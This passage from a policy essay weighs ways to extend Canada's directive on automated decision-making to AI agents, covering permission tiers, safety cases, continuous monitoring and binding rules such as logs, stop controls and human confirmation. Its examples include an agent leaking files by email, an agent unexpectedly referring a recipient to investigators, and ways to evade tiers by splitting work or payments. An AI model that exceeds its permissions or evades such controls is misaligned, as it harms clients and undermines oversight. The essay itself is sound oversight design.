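But the existing wording is enough only for agents that work on decisions, and only in departments that read it as broadly as TBS does. It would not cover the field checker that leaks files, and it does little where a department uses a narrower test, as IRCC has done. The argument about speed applies more to technical details than to basic duties. For example, a requirement to be able to stop an agent is unlikely to go out of date.

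### Treating every consequential step as a decision

The simplest way to extend the directive would be to define a decision as any step that could have significant consequences for a client. All the existing duties would then apply to each such step. If the benefits agent moved Jeanne Tremblay's file to the fraud queue, she would gain a right to recourse against the move. TBS would not need to design a new assessment or new safeguards.

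To cover accidental closures, TBS would also have to drop the condition that a decision comes from an authorised official. That would depart from the administrative law the directive is based on.

The strongest objection is the amount of extra work. At Level II, it might be manageable, since one notice on the application form could cover all the agent's steps and only refusals need individual explanations. At Level III, a human has to make every final decision, so if each of the agent's three state-changing actions counted as a final decision, officers would have to make up to 1,200 a day instead of 400.

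The word "consequential" could reduce that number by excluding minor steps, but someone would have to decide which steps are minor. Departments already disagree with TBS about what "assists" means, and a second vague term would give them more to disagree about. The wider definition would also do little to help the victims of a data leak.

### Assessing an agent by its permissions

A department could instead assess an agent by the actions its accounts allow and how easily employees can reverse them. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's description of the AIA, the directive's impact levels already vary with the duration and reversibility of the decision. The new assessment would extend this approach to every action an agent could take, whether or not it was part of a decision.

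The tiers below are an illustration, not a government proposal.

| Tier | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read and draft | Summarises a file for an officer |
| 2 | Make internal changes that staff can reverse before they affect a client | Moves a file between ordinary queues |
| 3 | Contact clients or change the progress of their cases | Requests a document or closes a file |
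| 4 | Do things that staff may be unable to reverse | Sends money or shares records outside the government |

The benefits agent would be in tier 3. If its account could also change applicants' bank details, it would move to tier 4, even if it had never used that permission. The field checker would be in tier 4 because it could email files to outsiders. The department could move it to tier 1 or 2 by removing its email access, which would take a few minutes and make a leak much less likely.

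Under a permissions test, the easiest way to get a lower rating is to make the agent less dangerous. This is an advantage over the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, where consultations and record-keeping can lower the score.

A department could cheat by splitting the work between two agents, one that recommends refusals, which is tier 1, and another that sends whatever letters the first one writes. The second agent would be in tier 3, but the department could describe it as a mail tool that exercises no judgment. Spending limits have the same weakness. If payments above $5,000 needed a stricter assessment, an agent could make ten payments of $1,000 instead of one of $10,000.

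TBS could respond by assessing agents that can pass work to each other as a group, with their permissions added together, and by applying spending limits to each client over a month instead of to each payment. This would catch the simple cases. Agents that exchange work through a shared folder or a database field, which is how ArriveCAN's mistake reached the health agency, would be harder to catch because someone would have to trace where each agent's output goes.

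A permissions test would also miss some harmful systems. An agent with only read access can still mislead an officer through its summaries of files, and the directive already covers such an agent. A permissions test should therefore supplement the directive's test, because replacing it would remove protection from people the directive now covers.

### Safety cases and continuous monitoring

Some critics want departments to prove more before they launch a system. In January 2025, the AI safety group AIGS Canada responded to TBS's fourth review with *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It called for mandatory safety cases, continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and scenario planning. It wanted safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation because failures of advanced AI systems could be so severe.

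A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The department might claim, for instance, that the benefits agent cannot close an eligible applicant's file without an officer noticing. It would then have to justify that claim, perhaps by showing that the agent's account cannot close files without an officer's approval and that testers tried to get round this restriction and failed. A reviewer could challenge each part of the argument, for example by asking whether another system closes files automatically, as in TBS's ticket case.

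A safety case is convincing only if it addresses the way the system is most likely to fail, whereas an AIA can be completed without doing so. A safety case would also suit agents better than a fixed questionnaire because it can cover whatever tools an agent has.

The evidence could be expensive, however. Suppose the department claims that its agent sends fewer than one wrong letter in 1,000. To be 95 per cent confident, it would need about 3,000 realistic test cases without an error. It would have to repeat much of this work whenever the supplier replaced the model, which might happen several times a year, whereas a nuclear plant keeps the same basic design for decades.

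Safety cases also need reviewers who can reject a weak argument. A nuclear regulator employs engineers who can do this, but the directive has no equivalent, so a department could write a long, confident document that nobody seriously challenged. It would make sense to start with a few systems, such as agents that can take irreversible actions or that help with Level III and IV decisions, and to have peer reviewers look for flaws in the argument instead of just checking that it is complete.

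AIGS Canada's request for continuous monitoring is easier to meet. The directive requires departments to monitor outcomes on a schedule, which could mean once a year. An agent taking 1,200 actions a day could do a lot of damage between checks. But monitoring also has to cover the right things. For the benefits agent, that includes whether each letter matches the officer's decision.

### Adding binding rules on actions

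The Treasury Board could leave the definition of a decision alone and add a few mandatory rules for any agent that can change a record, contact someone or spend money. It would not need a bill. Most of the content could come from TBS's own guide:

- before an agent gets an account, the department records its owner, identity and permissions;
- a person confirms any action that could harm a client before staff would have a chance to reverse it;
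- systems that the agent cannot alter log everything it does;
- the department tests the stop control before launch and regularly afterwards;
- anyone affected can reach an employee who has the authority to reverse the action.

Under these rules, the benefits agent could ask for a birth certificate on its own, as long as an officer checked the file before it closed. An officer would have to confirm refusals, closures and transfers to the fraud queue, even if the AIA had rated the agent Level II. Officers would not have to approve routine transfers or every record update, so there would be far fewer than 1,200 approvals a day. The directive would still govern the recommendation itself.

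The field checker would be covered too. Its owner would have to record that it can send email, and might well question why software for finding empty boxes needs to. If it leaked files anyway, the log would show which ones, so the department could warn the people affected.

The rules would also help with the run-time agent that unexpectedly refers a benefit recipient to investigators. A confirmation rule applies when the agent tries to act, so an employee would see the referral before the investigators did, even though nobody had predicted it.

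The most serious objection is that departments might ignore these rules, because as of the third review TBS had never disciplined anyone over the existing ones. Five more duties could just mean more forms, and a department that had not noticed it was using an agent would not fill them in. The Canada Revenue Agency would probably remain exempt unless Parliament changed its statute.

These duties would be easier to enforce than the directive's existing ones, because software can enforce several of them. An administrator can refuse to create an account for an agent with no recorded owner. The benefits system can keep a file open until an officer approves closing it, whichever account makes the request. That would stop an agent that the department had never registered, or one working through an employee's account.

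Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, recommends a similar approach, mainly for agents that members of the public use to deal with services. These agents may look exactly like ordinary customers. He advises organisations to check an agent's credentials where they can, but also to build safeguards into important actions, such as a spending cap, a fresh request for confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo the result. A department has the same difficulty telling agent from person when an employee's agent uses the employee's login. A receipt would also help applicants, since someone told that her file has moved to another queue can ask why.

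Building these limits into the benefits system would require officers to go through the same extra confirmation as agents, and changing an old government system can take years. In the meantime, a department could give its agents read-only accounts and have officers make the changes, which is slower but needs no new software.

TBS would still have to check that departments had set the limits correctly. Its guide suggests useful measures, including how long it takes to pause an agent, how long it takes to fix a mistake and the number of cases affected. If departments had to publish these figures every year, TBS could first check those that left them blank, because they had probably never tested their stop controls.
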